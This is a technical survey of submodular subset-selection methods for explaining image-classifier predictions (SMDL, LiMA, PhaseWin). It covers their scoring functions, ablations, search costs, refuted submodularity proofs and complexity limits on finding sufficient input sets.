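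A contrastive map also compares only two classes. With a thousand classes, a region that favours the true species over the predicted one may favour a third species even more. Subtracting one map from another also doesn't improve the resolution or remove the sampling noise of either. If both maps come from a 7 by 7 grid, their difference has the same grid, and a 16-pixel beak still fills a quarter of a cell.

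## Choosing image regions by submodular subset selection

A contrastive map still gives each region one fixed number. No single number is right for the background in the three-region bird example, because the background's effect depends on which other regions are visible. Subset selection scores sets of regions instead. The search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the region that raises the set's score most, so a region's place in the order depends on the regions already chosen. SMDL, LiMA and PhaseWin all work this way, but they differ in how they divide the image, how they score a set and how many sets they try.

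### Earlier searches

Ribeiro and colleagues already used submodular selection in the LIME paper, but to choose whole images rather than regions. Their "submodular pick" selects a few examples whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible, so that a person can judge a classifier without reading hundreds of maps. Elenberg and colleagues, in *Streaming Weak Submodularity* (2017), explained a single black-box prediction by searching for the best subset of its inputs. Chen and colleagues describe the results as similar to LIME's but with less computation.

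Other forerunners looked for a small sufficient set. Sufficient Input Subsets (Carter and colleagues, 2019) starts with the full input and repeatedly masks the feature whose removal lowers the confidence least. It then rebuilds a set from the features that survived longest, until the confidence passes a threshold. Shitole and colleagues (2021) use a beam search, which carries several promising sets forward at each step, to look for a small region that keeps at least 90% of the confidence on the whole image.

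In the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues object that this last method works only when the classifier is already confident. In the three-region bird example, the true species has a probability of 0.35 on the whole image, so the target is 0.315, and the head alone exceeds it with 0.40. The search can stop there without finding that the head and wing together give 0.80. If the true species started at 0.01, almost any small part of the image might reach the target.

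### Grouping the patches

SMDL starts from an existing attribution map, called the prior map, which can come from Grad-CAM, RISE, HSIC-Attribution or a similar method. It cuts the image into an N by N grid of square patches, shrinks the prior map to the same grid and ranks the patches by their values. It then splits the ranking into m groups of d = N²/m patches each, so that the top d patches form the first group, the next d form the second, and so on. Each group becomes one region for the search, represented as an image in which everything outside those patches is black.

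Chen and colleagues split each bird image into 100 patches of about 22 by 22 pixels, in 25 groups of four. Each group covers 4% of the image, and its patches need not touch. They split each face photograph, which was only 112 pixels wide, into 784 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, in 98 groups of eight.

The grouping keeps the search short. Ordering 25 groups takes 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 evaluations, while ordering 100 separate patches would take 5,050. But the search can only reorder the groups, not split them. If the prior map ranks the decisive patch 37th, it shares a group with the patches ranked 38th to 40th, and SMDL has to take all four or none. This limit matters most for wrong predictions, where the standard maps are least reliable.

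### Four scores for a set

SMDL gives each candidate set S a value F(S), which is the sum of four scores. Only two of the scores depend on the target class.

The confidence score comes from a second network, which Chen and colleagues trained by a method called evidential deep learning. Such a network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each of the K classes. When it sees the image with only S visible, the score is

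confidence(S) = 1 − K / [(e₁ + 1) + (e₂ + 1) + … + (e_K + 1)]

With 200 bird species and no evidence for any of them, the fraction is 200/200 and the score is 0. With 1,800 units of evidence in total, the score is 1 − 200/2,000 = 0.9. The score is meant to steer the search away from masked images unlike anything in the training data. It is equally high whichever species the evidence favours, so a set of regions that makes the network confident in the wrong species also scores well. The second network was always a ResNet-101, so when the classifier being explained is a different one, such as VGG-19, the score does not measure that classifier's confidence.

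The other three scores use the classifier's features, the list of numbers it computes just before its final layer. The effectiveness score rewards variety. It takes the features of each region shown alone, measures the cosine distance to the most similar other region in the set, and adds up these distances:

effectiveness(S) = Σ over regions i in S of [smallest distance from i to another region in S]

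Two patches of the same brown feathers have similar features, so adding the second gains little. The target class plays no part here either.

The consistency score measures sufficiency. It compares the features of the visible regions with a target direction f:

consistency(S) = cos(features of the image showing only S, f)

For birds, f is the final layer's list of weights for the target species. For faces, where the system compares photographs of people, f is the feature list of the whole photograph.

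The collaboration score measures necessity, by applying the same comparison to what is left when S is masked:

collaboration(S) = 1 − cos(features of the image with S masked, f)

It is high if the rest of the image no longer resembles the target. Chen and colleagues consider it most useful early in the search, because a region may have little effect alone but be essential in combination with others.

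Counting necessity as well as sufficiency helps when regions matter only in combination. Suppose regions X and Y give the target class a probability of 0.9 together but zero separately. A third region gives 0.1 by itself and adds nothing to the pair. A search based only on sufficiency would begin with the third region. But masking either X or Y in the full image lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and masking the third region changes nothing, so a search that also counts necessity begins with X or Y.

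### The search on the three-region bird

Greedy search computes F for the current set plus each remaining region, keeps the best and repeats. The three-region table contains only probabilities, so it cannot supply all four scores. It is enough for the simpler value that Gu and colleagues use in PhaseWin, which has only a sufficiency part and a necessity part:

F(S) = G(S) + G(V) − G(V without S)

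G is the target-class probability and V is the whole image. G(V) is the same for every set, so it does not affect the order.

| Set S | G(S) | G(V without S) | F(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| W | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| H, W | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| H, B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| W, B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| H, W, B | 0.35 | 0 | 0.70 |

In the first round the search selects the head, which has the highest value (0.55). In the second round it compares the head and wing (1.10) with the head and background (0.30) and adds the wing. Only the background remains, and adding it lowers the value to 0.70. The resulting order, H, W, B, was also the best on both the insertion and the deletion score. The search evaluated F six times, but never on the wing and background together.

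The necessity part works differently on a misclassified image than on a correctly classified one. The background's value of −0.40 comes almost entirely from the 0.80 obtained when the background is masked. The necessity part therefore moves a distracting region to the back of the order, even though the true class's response is already low.

This works less well if there are two distractors and either one is enough to spoil the prediction. Masking only one of them leaves the true class at zero, and so does showing any single helpful region. Every region has the same value in the first round, so the search picks one arbitrarily. If it starts with a distractor, it can no longer reach the good combination, because it never removes a region it has added.

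### The intended guarantee

Greedy search has a famous guarantee for functions that are submodular and monotone, meaning that adding an item never lowers the value. If the empty set has the value 0 and S* is the best possible set of k items, the set S that greedy search finds after k steps satisfies

F(S) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × F(S*) ≈ 0.63 × F(S*)

Chen and colleagues take this result from a 1978 paper by Nemhauser and colleagues. At any step, adding all k items of S* would close the gap between the current value and F(S*). Because returns diminish, the items' separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one item must close 1/k or more of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e. The bound is slightly better for small sets, at 75% of the best value for two items and 64% for 25.

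Each stage of a greedy run is the greedy solution for that number of groups, so the guarantee would apply to a selection of four groups as well as to one of ten. However, it would apply to F, not directly to the class probability. It also depends on both properties, which Chen and colleagues derived for SMDL by assuming that each region is small and contributes to the explanation. The bird example has neither property, because the wing adds 0.40 at the start but 0.55 after the head, and the background lowers the value. The LiMA paper no longer assumes either property.

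### Naming the true class

When SMDL explains an error, its target is the true class, so the prior map is for that class and f becomes that class's weights in the final layer. The search orders the groups as usual. The program then reveals them one by one, records the true class's probability, and stops when it peaks. The groups revealed by then, with the rest of the image still dark, are the evidence for the true class.

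In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues show four such birds, including a lazuli bunting that the classifier mistook for a tree sparrow and an orchard oriole that it mistook for a hooded oriole. They call the dark regions "the cause of model prediction errors".

If the probability peaks after eight of the 25 groups, the seventeen groups in the dark part may include some that support the wrong species, some that have no effect, and some that support the true species but repeat evidence already shown. Only the groups that support the wrong species help explain the error. A user could identify them by masking each dark group in the full image and checking how both species' probabilities change.

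None of the four scores includes the wrong class, although Chen and colleagues want the search to avoid regions with a strong response to it. The consistency score discourages choosing such regions indirectly. Suppose the features are two numbers, the first supporting the true species and the second something else. The head alone gives (3, 0), and adding the background gives (4, 3). The raw score for the true species rises from 3 to 4, but the cosine falls from 1 to 4/5 because the features now point partly in another direction. The consistency score therefore counts the background as harmful, although a map of the raw score would count it as helpful.

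That is an advantage over the true-class maps of the previous section, but an imprecise one. The cosine falls for any feature that points away from the target, whether or not it supports the species the classifier wrongly chose. If two similar species have similar weights, evidence for the wrong one hardly lowers the cosine. PhaseWin accounts for such evidence more directly because its G is a softmax probability, which compares the true class with all the other classes.

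### What the ablations show about SMDL

An ablation removes one part of a method and measures how much performance drops. For their ablation, Chen and colleagues ran SMDL with different combinations of the four scores on images of faces and correctly classified birds, always using HSIC-Attribution as the prior map.

| Scores used | Birds: insertion | Birds: deletion | Faces: insertion | Faces: deletion |
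|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.726 | 0.061 | 0.575 | 0.105 |
| All but confidence | 0.717 | 0.063 | 0.574 | 0.107 |
| All but effectiveness | 0.723 | 0.062 | 0.262 | 0.199 |
| All but consistency | 0.675 | 0.065 | 0.571 | 0.107 |
| All but collaboration | 0.709 | 0.081 | 0.575 | 0.109 |
| Confidence only | 0.346 | 0.385 | 0.180 | 0.316 |
| Effectiveness only | 0.638 | 0.084 | 0.562 | 0.121 |
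| Consistency only | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.285 |
| Collaboration only | 0.541 | 0.077 | 0.305 | 0.159 |

Using all four scores gives the best result in every column, but often by very little. The confidence score is nearly useless alone and adds less than 0.01 to the insertion score when combined with the other three. It can also make results worse, since raising its weight from 1 to 20 lowered the insertion score for birds from 0.726 to 0.598.

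On faces, the effectiveness score alone reaches an insertion score of 0.562 out of a possible 0.575, although it measures only how different the regions are from one another. This is odd, because a score that ignores the target should not be able to explain a particular prediction. Part of the reason may be that the prior map had already sorted the patches by importance before the search began. The equal weights may also contribute, because a region that differs from the others can easily add more to the sum of distances than one region changes a cosine.

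On misclassified birds, Chen and colleagues tested only the two scores that depend on the class. The average highest confidence in the true species was 0.451 with both scores, 0.422 without the collaboration score, and 0.260 without the consistency score.

The most informative ablation is the one that removes the prior map, because the answer depends on whether the classifier was right. On correctly classified birds, the prior map helped a great deal. The insertion score was 0.726 with it, but 0.690 when SMDL searched over 49 separate patches, 0.616 with 100 patches and 0.581 with 196. On misclassified birds, the search found higher peaks without the prior map:

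| Misclassified birds | Highest confidence, first 25% of image | Highest confidence, whole range | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC prior, 25 groups | 0.243 | 0.451 | 0.177 |
| No prior, 25 patches | 0.260 | 0.451 | 0.171 |
| No prior, 49 patches | 0.243 | 0.499 | 0.162 |
| No prior, 100 patches | 0.202 | 0.524 | 0.152 |
| No prior, 144 patches | 0.167 | 0.547 | 0.125 |

Finer patches allow better combinations, but the search takes longer to reach them, probably because a single small patch on a black image gives the classifier almost no information and the early choices are close to guesses. The groups from the prior map are no finer than a 5 by 5 grid and reach the same peak as that grid, so the information in the prior map helped very little for wrong predictions.

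In the slides, Chen and colleagues report an early trial of other ways to divide the image. The insertion score was 0.724 with the prior map, 0.760 with the superpixel program SLICO, 0.886 with another superpixel program, SEED, and only 0.680 with Segment Anything, a large model that outlines objects and their parts.

### What LiMA changed

LiMA drops the prior map. It normally cuts the image into 49 superpixels with SLICO, but can use Segment Anything instead. Segment Anything's regions overlap, so LiMA removes each overlap from the larger region, throws out very small pieces, and collects everything left over into one more region.

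The better way to divide the image depends on the photograph. Chen and colleagues compared SLICO and Segment Anything on six photographs. In three of them, including one of a marmot, LiMA had to reveal an average of 21.6% of the image with SLICO and 66.5% with Segment Anything, whose regions were so large that they mixed helpful and harmful evidence. In the other three, including one of a toaster, the averages were 61.3% with SLICO and 18.1% with Segment Anything, because SLICO split the useful evidence across many superpixels. The six photographs were hand-picked, so they don't show how often each method fails.

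The consistency, collaboration and effectiveness scores stay almost the same. For models that match images with text, such as CLIP, the target direction is now the encoded name of the class. The confidence score no longer needs a network of its own. LiMA computes it from the entropy of the classifier's output, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over C classes:

confidence(S) = 1 + [Σ P(c) log P(c)] / log C

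The score is 1 if one class has all the probability and 0 if all classes are equally probable. It still doesn't depend on which class is most probable. The score can also be high when two classes are tied. For example, it is 0.90 if the probability is split evenly between two of a thousand classes.

The weights changed most. SMDL counted all four scores equally. LiMA multiplies consistency by 20, collaboration by 5, confidence by 0.05 and effectiveness by 0.01. A change of 0.01 in consistency is now worth 0.2, four times as much as the whole range of the confidence score. Confidence and effectiveness can do little more than break ties. An ablation on 100 ImageNet photographs with ImageBind confirms this:

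| Score removed | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | 0.122 |
| Consistency | 0.569 | 0.105 |
| Collaboration | 0.632 | 0.244 |
| Confidence | 0.734 | 0.124 |
| Effectiveness | 0.731 | 0.122 |

Removing the confidence score made no real difference on photographs. On sound recordings, which LiMA handles as pictures of their frequencies, removing it raised the insertion score from 0.396 to 0.428. The effectiveness score, which SMDL's face results depended on, hardly matters in LiMA. The results in the other two rows nearly follow from how the scores are defined, since consistency rewards what the insertion score measures and collaboration rewards what the deletion score measures.

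For misclassified images, LiMA needs both the consistency and collaboration scores. With ImageBind, the average highest confidence was 0.756 with both, 0.639 without collaboration and 0.611 without consistency. The insertion score fell more, from 0.468 with both to 0.295 without collaboration and 0.269 without consistency. The large effect of the collaboration score is consistent with the three-region bird example, where the necessity part moved the background to the end.

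LiMA also displays errors more informatively than SMDL. It plots the probabilities of the true class and the wrong class together as the regions appear, and marks the point where the true class overtakes the wrong one. On the map, green regions tend to support the true class and red ones the wrong class. A viewer can see which later regions bring the wrong answer back, whereas SMDL shows them as one undivided dark area.

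### Searching from both ends

Ordering n regions by ordinary greedy search takes n(n + 1)/2 evaluations of F, or 1,225 for 49 regions. LiMA needs fewer because it fills the order from the front and the back at the same time. In each round it evaluates all the remaining regions and puts the best one in the next place from the front. It then tests each of the eight that scored worst together with the regions already at the back, and puts the one with the lowest value in the next place from the back.

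LiMA needs 805 evaluations to order 49 regions. In each of the first 20 rounds, it places one region at each end of the ordering. Over these rounds, the forward step takes 49 + 47 + … + 11 = 600 evaluations, and testing the worst eight regions each time adds 20 × 8 = 160. The remaining nine regions are too few for the backward step, so ordinary greedy search orders them in 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 evaluations.

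The same procedure gives these counts for other numbers of regions:

| Regions | Ordinary greedy search | LiMA's search |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 325 | 253 |
| 49 | 1,225 | 805 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 2,934 |
| 121 | 7,381 | 4,189 |

With more regions, the saving approaches one half, but the number of evaluations still rises with the square of the number of regions. Each evaluation requires two runs of the model, one with the set visible and one with it masked. Chen and colleagues put the maximum for 49 regions at 1,660 runs, compared with 2,500 for ordinary greedy search. Both figures include 50 extra runs, presumably one for each region shown alone, which the effectiveness score requires, and one for the whole image.

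On ImageBind, searching from both ends lowered the insertion score to 0.746, from 0.810 with ordinary greedy search. Testing only the single worst region instead of the eight worst lowered the insertion score further, to 0.645, while testing sixteen raised it to 0.754. The deletion score hardly changed with eight or more. LiMA was supposed to find regions that are useful in combination, but it places the first regions at the back when the front contains only one or two others. It may therefore reject a region that would have become useful later, once combined with others.

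Finer superpixels help mainly on misclassified images. For correctly classified images, going from 49 to 100 regions barely changed the insertion score, from 0.746 to 0.749. For misclassified images, going from 49 to 121 regions raised the average highest confidence from 0.756 to 0.825 and the insertion score from 0.468 to 0.529. Using 121 regions instead of 49 takes about five times as many evaluations, by the counts above.

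After the search, LiMA turns the order into a heat map. The first region gets a base value, and each later region gets the value of the one before it minus the size of the change it caused:

a(i) = a(i − 1) − |change in consistency + collaboration when region i is added|

Under this rule, the order of regions on a LiMA map is meaningful, but the differences in brightness don't show how much each region contributed. With the values from the three-region table, the head gets the base value b, the wing gets b − 0.55 and the background gets b − 0.95. The wing appears much dimmer than the head, although it raised F by exactly as much. A useless region added right after the wing would not change F, so it would get the same brightness as the wing. Chen and colleagues report only a modest benefit over equal steps. On ImageBind, a measure of how well the assigned values predict the drop in output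 when regions are masked rose from 0.338 to 0.355.

### PhaseWin

PhaseWin keeps only the sufficiency and necessity parts, with equal weights, and tries to avoid evaluating every remaining region in every round. Gu and colleagues reason that many regions carry the same evidence, so once the search has chosen one patch of a bird's head, the other patches of the head add little and their exact order hardly matters.

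The search therefore runs in phases:

1. PhaseWin evaluates all the remaining regions once and adds the best one. The gain from this region, the anchor, becomes the reference for the phase.
2. It sorts the others by their gains in the same scan. Those above a certain fraction of the reference become candidates, those below a much smaller fraction drop out of the search, and those in between wait for the next phase.
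3. It takes the best candidates, 16 at a time when the image has 50 regions, and evaluates some of them again, because their gains may have changed since the scan. The simplest rule checks only the top candidate, while others check every candidate close to the top.
4. A candidate whose new gain is still large enough joins the set, or waits a little so that the search can try others first. When a new gain falls too far below the reference, the phase ends and a new scan begins.

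In the three-region bird example, suppose a candidate needs at least half of the reference gain. The first scan gives 0.55 for the head, 0.40 for the wing and −0.40 for the background. PhaseWin makes the head the anchor, keeps the wing because it passes the threshold of 0.275, and drops the background. It then re-evaluates the wing, finds a gain of 0.55, and adds it to the set. PhaseWin finds the best pair in four evaluations, while ordinary greedy search needs five.

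It has also permanently discarded the background. Gu and colleagues set the lower threshold so low that regions rarely drop out, but a negative gain is below any positive threshold. Discarding the background is right for the bird, but the same rule would wrongly discard a region that lowers the response at first and raises it later in combination with others.

The number of evaluations depends on the number of phases, which varies by image. If the regions fall into q groups that each carry one kind of evidence, and some further assumptions hold, PhaseWin takes at most q + 1 phases. With 50 regions and five kinds of evidence, the scans would take at most 6 × 50 = 300 evaluations, plus the second looks, compared with 1,275 for ordinary greedy search. For a fixed number of kinds of evidence, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than its square.

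A user can trade speed for quality by changing the window size and the threshold for ending a phase. In an ablation on object detection, PhaseWin's insertion score rose steadily towards that of greedy search as Gu and colleagues allowed more evaluations. At the top of the range, PhaseWin sometimes scored higher than greedy search, because waiting let it escape a poor early choice. The shortcut fails when the first scan predicts later gains poorly. Gu and colleagues found such unstable rankings in about 13.1% of images in their classification tests. On the rest, PhaseWin stayed within 2% of greedy search.

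### Two other variants

*Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the search from classifiers to models that find objects in a picture. Such a model gives each object a box as well as a label, so a set of regions is a good explanation only if it recovers both. The method, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2025, uses ordinary greedy search and, according to Gu and colleagues, the same two-sided value as PhaseWin. Only G has to change, for example to a detection score that also depends on how much the predicted box overlaps the target box. Besides giving a wrong label, the model may mark the wrong object or miss the object altogether. With 100 regions, greedy search needs 5,050 evaluations and 10,100 runs of the model for each object, and this amount of computation was the original reason for developing PhaseWin.

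Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, found that when photographs differ from those the classifier learned from, existing subset methods become much less reliable, choosing redundant regions and giving unstable explanations. Their version, which appeared at the WACV conference in 2026, makes small changes to the network's weights, uses gradients to estimate the uncertainty layer by layer, and uses these estimates to guide the submodular selection. It needs no extra training or second model, unlike SMDL's confidence score, which had a similar purpose but required a separately trained network. Gupta and colleagues report that their method also improved the explanations of ordinary photographs.

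## Theory: what has been proved about the search and about attribution in general

The guarantee that greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best value requires that returns diminish and that adding a region never lowers the value. Chen and colleagues claimed both properties for SMDL and gave proofs in an appendix to the 2024 paper, but neither proof works. In 2026 the same research group proved that the core of the value function can have diminishing returns only in a trivial case. Two more general results limit what any fast search can guarantee and what a user can learn from some of the standard maps.

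### The 2024 proof

Write the gain from adding region α to a set S as

Δ(α | S) = F(S with α) − F(S)

Returns diminish if Δ(α | A) ≥ Δ(α | B) whenever the set B contains everything in A. Chen and colleagues test this for each of SMDL's four scores and then add up the results.

For the confidence score, they assume that α is small, so the output of the second network changes by roughly its gradient times the region. They treat this product as zero, which makes the gain about zero for both A and B, and conclude that the two gains are about equal. They handle the consistency and collaboration scores in nearly the same way. A first-order approximation leaves a small gain in both cases, and the difference between two small gains is about zero.

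But diminishing returns requires a region to add at least as much to a small set as to a larger set containing it, and this can fail even when both gains are close to zero. For example, a region might add 0.010 to the small set and 0.012 to the larger one. The gains also can't all be negligible, because they add up to the whole difference between a black image and the photograph.

The gain from a single region can also be large. In the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues counted the steps at which one more region changed the target response by more than 0.5, although a region typically covers about 2% of the image. On 1,000 correctly classified images, they found more of these jumps in larger models and in models trained on more data.

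The proof that the value never falls comes close to assuming its conclusion. Chen and colleagues assume that the added region "is contributing to model interpretation". They take this to mean that the gradient is positive, which makes the gain positive. The two proofs also conflict, because the change in the confidence score is zero in one and positive in the other.

The assumption fits wrong predictions worst. If every region helped the true class, the whole photograph would be the best set, and no region could cause the error. SMDL explains an error by stopping when the score for the true class peaks and leaving the rest of the image dark, which makes sense only if some regions lower that score.

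### The effectiveness score

For the effectiveness score, the appendix contains a real inequality instead of an approximation. Since the other three scores contribute roughly zero, the whole proof rests on it. The gain has two parts:

Δ(α | S) = (distance from α to the nearest region in S) − ε

Here ε is the total amount by which α shortens the nearest-neighbour distances of the regions already in S. The first part can only shrink as S grows, because a larger set may contain a closer neighbour. But ε can grow or shrink. A larger set has more regions that might be close to α, but the extra regions may already have given the old ones closer neighbours, so α shortens their distances by less. Chen and colleagues overlook this second effect and argue that ε can only grow.

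To illustrate the effect, suppose each region's features are a direction in a plane, so the distance between two regions is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.

- Start with two regions, at 10° and 80°. Each is 0.658 from the other, so the effectiveness score is 1.316. Adding a region at 45° leaves all three with a nearest neighbour only 0.181 away, and the score falls to 0.543. The gain is −0.77.
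- Start instead with four regions, at 0°, 10°, 80° and 90°. Each already has a neighbour 10° away. Adding the region at 45° changes none of those distances and contributes its own 0.181. The gain is +0.18.

The larger set gains more from the same region, so returns do not diminish. In the first case, the score also falls when the set grows.

An even simpler failure occurs at the start of the search. A set with only one region has no nearest other region, and the 2024 formula doesn't define the score for this case. The LiMA paper sets it to zero, so adding the bird's wing to an empty set gains nothing. But if the head and the wing are 0.3 apart, adding the wing to the head raises the score from 0 to 0.6, because each region now counts its distance to the other. A different rule for single regions could fix this case but not the example with four directions.

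These examples refute the proof, but the complete four-part sum may still satisfy diminishing returns on some photographs, because the other scores could compensate.

### Why a two-sided score cannot have diminishing returns

Gu and colleagues settle the matter for the simpler two-sided value that PhaseWin uses:

F(S) = G(S) + G(V) − G(V without S)

Their proof starts from a symmetry. If F(S) and F(V without S) are added together, most of the terms cancel:

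F(S) + F(V without S) = 2G(V)

They then assume that F is submodular and apply the definition to the complements of two arbitrary sets A and B:

F(V without A) + F(V without B) ≥ F(V without both) + F(V without their overlap)

The symmetry lets them replace each term by 2G(V) minus the value of the complementary set. The constants cancel and the minus signs reverse the inequality:

F(A) + F(B) ≤ F(A and B combined) + F(overlap of A and B)

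This is the definition of increasing returns. A function that has both diminishing and increasing returns is modular, meaning that each region adds a fixed amount regardless of what else is in the set. Greedy search on a modular function only sorts the regions by their fixed values.

A more direct argument compares adding a region first with adding it last. Adding it first changes the visible image from blank to that region alone, and the remaining image from the whole photograph to the photograph without the region. Adding it last makes the same two changes with the roles exchanged, so the region's first gain always equals its last gain. If returns diminished, every gain in between would have to be the same too.

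The three-region bird confirms the symmetry and breaks diminishing returns:

| Region | Gain when added first | Gain when added second | Gain when added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Wing | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Background | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.40 |

All three regions gain 0.15 more in second place than in first or last place.

Redundant regions cause the same problem, which is more surprising because redundancy is the usual reason for expecting diminishing returns. Suppose a bird's head covers three patches, any one of them gives the true species a probability of 0.6, and nothing else in the photograph matters. The first patch gains 0.6 because it is sufficient by itself. The second gains nothing. The third gains another 0.6 because masking the selected patches now removes the whole head.

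Gu and colleagues argue that the response G has no uniform pattern either, since some regions repeat each other's evidence and others are useful only in combination. Their test uses the fact that the gains of greedy search never rise from one step to the next under a submodular function, so a response curve that steepens shows that the function is not submodular. On one photograph, the curve for the object detector Grounding DINO flattened with a few exceptions, while the curve for Florence-2 steepened strongly. Gains that never rise do not prove that a function is submodular. On the three-region bird, the greedy gains are 0.55, 0.55 and −0.40, but F is not submodular.

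### What the theorem covers

The theorem makes no assumption about the classifier, but it requires the two parts of F to have equal weights. SMDL's consistency and collaboration scores meet this condition because, when G is the cosine between the image features and the target direction, their sum differs from F only by a constant. This part of SMDL's value function is therefore submodular only in the trivial case. The theorem does not cover the full four-part sum, because the confidence and effectiveness scores lack the symmetry and could in principle offset the violations of submodularity.

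LiMA differs because it multiplies consistency by 20 and collaboration by 5, so a region's gain when added first no longer has to equal its gain when added last. With these weights, the sum can be submodular only if G is. The bird's probabilities are not submodular, because with them as G, the wing adds 6.5 to the sum on its own and 8.75 after the head.

Chen and colleagues have since withdrawn the claim. The revised LiMA paper describes submodular optimisation only as an inspiration for the search, and justifies the search by its experimental results instead of an approximation guarantee. Gu and colleagues likewise replaced the submodular account given in their earlier conference paper on PhaseWin.

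### PhaseWin's own guarantee

In place of the old bound, Gu and colleagues offer a new one for the first k regions that PhaseWin selects:

F(selected) ≥ C × [F(best set of k) − kε]

C = [1 − (1 − κ(1 + kρ)/k)ᵏ] / (1 + kρ)

Here κ is the share of the best available gain that every accepted region must reach, ρ is the threshold for discarding regions, and ε limits the gain from repeating evidence. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0, C is the usual factor for greedy search, which is 65% for ten regions. With κ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, C drops to 39%.

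The bound requires F never to fall when a region joins the set, which already excludes the three-region bird. It also needs assumptions 1 and 2 below. Gu and colleagues add assumption 3 to derive a similar bound for G, the response itself:

1. The regions fall into blocks that each carry one kind of evidence. Opening a new block brings a large gain, with diminishing returns across blocks, and every further region from an open block brings at most ε. For PhaseWin's approximate search rules, ε must also be smaller than κ times the smallest gain from opening a block.
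2. Until a block is open, at least one of its regions is still available to the search. Gu and colleagues consider this harmless in practice, because PhaseWin rarely discards regions.
3. F stays close enough to G that a good value of F implies a good value of G. Formally, F must lie between λ₁G + b₁ and λ₂G + b₂ for some constants.

A counterexample shows why the third assumption is necessary. Arrange the regions in a row and let G be the number of neighbouring pairs in which exactly one region is visible. Showing a set or its complement gives the same count, so F is zero for every set and cannot guide the search. With 50 regions, revealing them from left to right never raises G above 1, while revealing every second region first raises it to 49. No classifier behaves like this, but a proof has to exclude the case by assumption.

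A more serious problem with the first assumption follows from the symmetry in Gu and colleagues' own theorem. If a region shares its block with another, adding it first opens the block and brings a large gain, while adding it last, when the block is already open, may bring at most ε. But the symmetry makes a region's first and last gains equal, so a large gain would have to equal a small one. All the conditions can therefore hold together only if every block contains a single region. In that case, there is no repeated evidence to skip, and the result that PhaseWin needs few phases loses its value because there are as many blocks as regions.

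The three-patch head has gains of 0.6, 0 and 0.6, so the block picture is correct for the second patch and wrong only for the third. By the third patch the search has usually found the useful evidence, so the symmetry weakens the proof much more than it weakens the search.

### Why greedy search can still work

Without a guarantee, the search could still perform well or poorly. Gu and colleagues point out that the insertion score rewards orders in which the response rises early, and greedy search chooses the largest immediate rise at every step. The search therefore favours what the score rewards, which helps to explain high insertion scores but makes them weaker evidence that the maps are good in other respects.

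The argument behind the 63% bound also works under a milder condition. It needs the separate gains of the regions in the best set to add up to at least the gain from adding them all together. Suppose they reach only a fraction γ of it. Each greedy step then closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap instead of 1/k, and after k steps the search has reached at least

1 − (1 − γ/k)ᵏ

of the best value, provided that no selected region does harm. The idea is known as weak submodularity, and it appears in the title of the paper by Elenberg and colleagues mentioned earlier.

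For the bird, the head alone gains 0.55 and the wing alone gains 0.40, a total of 0.95, while the two together gain 1.10. So γ is 0.95/1.10, or about 0.86, and the formula guarantees that greedy search reaches at least 68% of the best value for two regions, though here it finds the best pair.

The same formula gives no guarantee in the earlier example with two distractors, either of which spoils the prediction. No single region has any effect at the start, so the separate gains add up to zero and γ is zero. Such interference is more plausible on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, so the theory offers the least support for explaining wrong predictions, where support is most needed.

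### How hard it is to find a small sufficient set

A better search algorithm could not remove the problem in general. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies classifiers that are Boolean circuits, which combine d inputs of 0 or 1 into a single output through AND, OR and NOT operations. Neural networks can reproduce such circuits, so the results also limit methods meant to work for every network.

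They define sufficiency by probability. Fix the inputs in a set S at their actual values x and draw all the others at random. The set is δ-relevant if the output Φ stays the same with probability at least δ:

P(Φ(y) = Φ(x), given that y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

Their first theorem shows that, for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is NP^PP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in the complexity class NP^PP. The problem is difficult both because the number of candidate sets grows exponentially and because checking even one set exactly means counting over all possible values of the hidden inputs.

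Sampling solves the second difficulty. A test with 220 random fillings can tell a set with a probability of at least 0.9 from one below 0.8 and be right at least two times out of three, and repeating the test makes errors rarer. The first difficulty remains. The second theorem states that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest relevant set to within a factor of d^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1. (P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) Answering "all d inputs" is already correct to within a factor of d, so no fast method can do much better on every circuit.

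The proof turns a logic problem into a question about explanations. Wäldchen and colleagues start with a formula for which it is hard to tell whether any assignment of true and false satisfies it. They build a circuit that outputs 1 if the formula is satisfied or if every input in a large extra block is 1. A small set of inputs is enough to keep the output at 1 if the formula has a solution, but otherwise the set must contain nearly the whole extra block. Even a rough estimate of the smallest set's size would therefore show whether the formula has a solution.

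*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) presents the same two theorems and treats the second as more relevant in practice.

SMDL and LiMA mask hidden regions with black instead of drawing them at random, so checking a set takes only one run. The search is still hard in the worst case. If every input is 1 and masking turns it into 0, then deciding whether some visible set makes the circuit output 1 is the original logic puzzle. The best sufficiency value is 1 if the puzzle has a solution and 0 otherwise, so a fast search that always reached 63% of the best value, or any other fixed positive share, would solve the puzzle. A guarantee like the one claimed for SMDL therefore requires the classifier to have some special property.

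These results describe the worst case as the number of inputs grows. They do not show that finding the best set is hard for a trained bird classifier with 49 regions. It may be easy, but nobody can infer that from the method alone.

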